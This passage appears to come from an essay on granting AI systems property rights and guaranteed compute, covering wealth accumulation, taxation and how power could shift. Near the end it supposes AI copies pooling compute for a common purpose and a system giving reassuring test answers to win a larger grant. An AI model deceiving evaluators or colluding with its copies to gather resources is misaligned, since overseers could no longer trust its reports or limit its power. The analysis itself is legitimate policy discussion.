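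AI wealth is a concern even if every AI obeys the law. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) asks whether AI systems could together hold enough wealth to move markets, affect politics or keep resources from human use. It is cautious even about letting them manage property for people, because managing and owning can become hard to tell apart in practice. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the same concern about AI-run companies and answers that governments can tax and redistribute the companies' assets. It adds that human owners might pay the AI systems a salary by letting them use some of those assets for their own goals.

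Taxation can limit accumulation only while people control the legislature, and the right rate is hard to choose. Salib and Goldstein warn that extreme taxes would destroy the benefits of giving AI systems property, since a system that cannot keep its earnings has little stake in the law. A tax low enough to preserve that stake might still let AI systems' share grow for decades. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues on economic grounds for accepting some of this risk, because giving AI systems property and contract rights would lead to better outcomes in an economy that AI workers might transform as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People could be much better off in such an economy and still have less say in how it was run.

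### What better numbers could settle

Some of these disputes are mostly about quantities. Whether ten cents a day is a small payment depends on the number of copies, the safety margin and the total supply of chips, which a developer could measure. Whether AI owners would fear for their own property depends on how many independent systems there are and how quickly new ones overtake old ones. Estimates of both are poor but should improve as the systems arrive.

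The aims of AI systems matter little when their guaranteed compute is tiny, but they matter a great deal when it reaches 4% of the world's total. A hostile model with two minutes of chip time a day could do almost nothing unless it worked with millions of copies. At 4%, copies that spent their compute on separate purposes would be an ordinary group of customers, but copies that saved it for a common purpose would be among the largest owners of compute in the world. A developer cannot tell which kind of system it has built by counting chips. Tests of how copies treat one another's income and how they choose between gambles would be more useful, though a system that wanted a larger grant would have a reason to give reassuring answers.

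Barnett and his critics would still disagree even if everyone knew how much power a guarantee would shift and what the AI systems' aims were. Two people could agree that a guarantee would leave humans rich, safe and holding 5% of the world's wealth, and still disagree about whether to grant it, because one cares mainly about how well people and AI systems live and the other about who makes the decisions.
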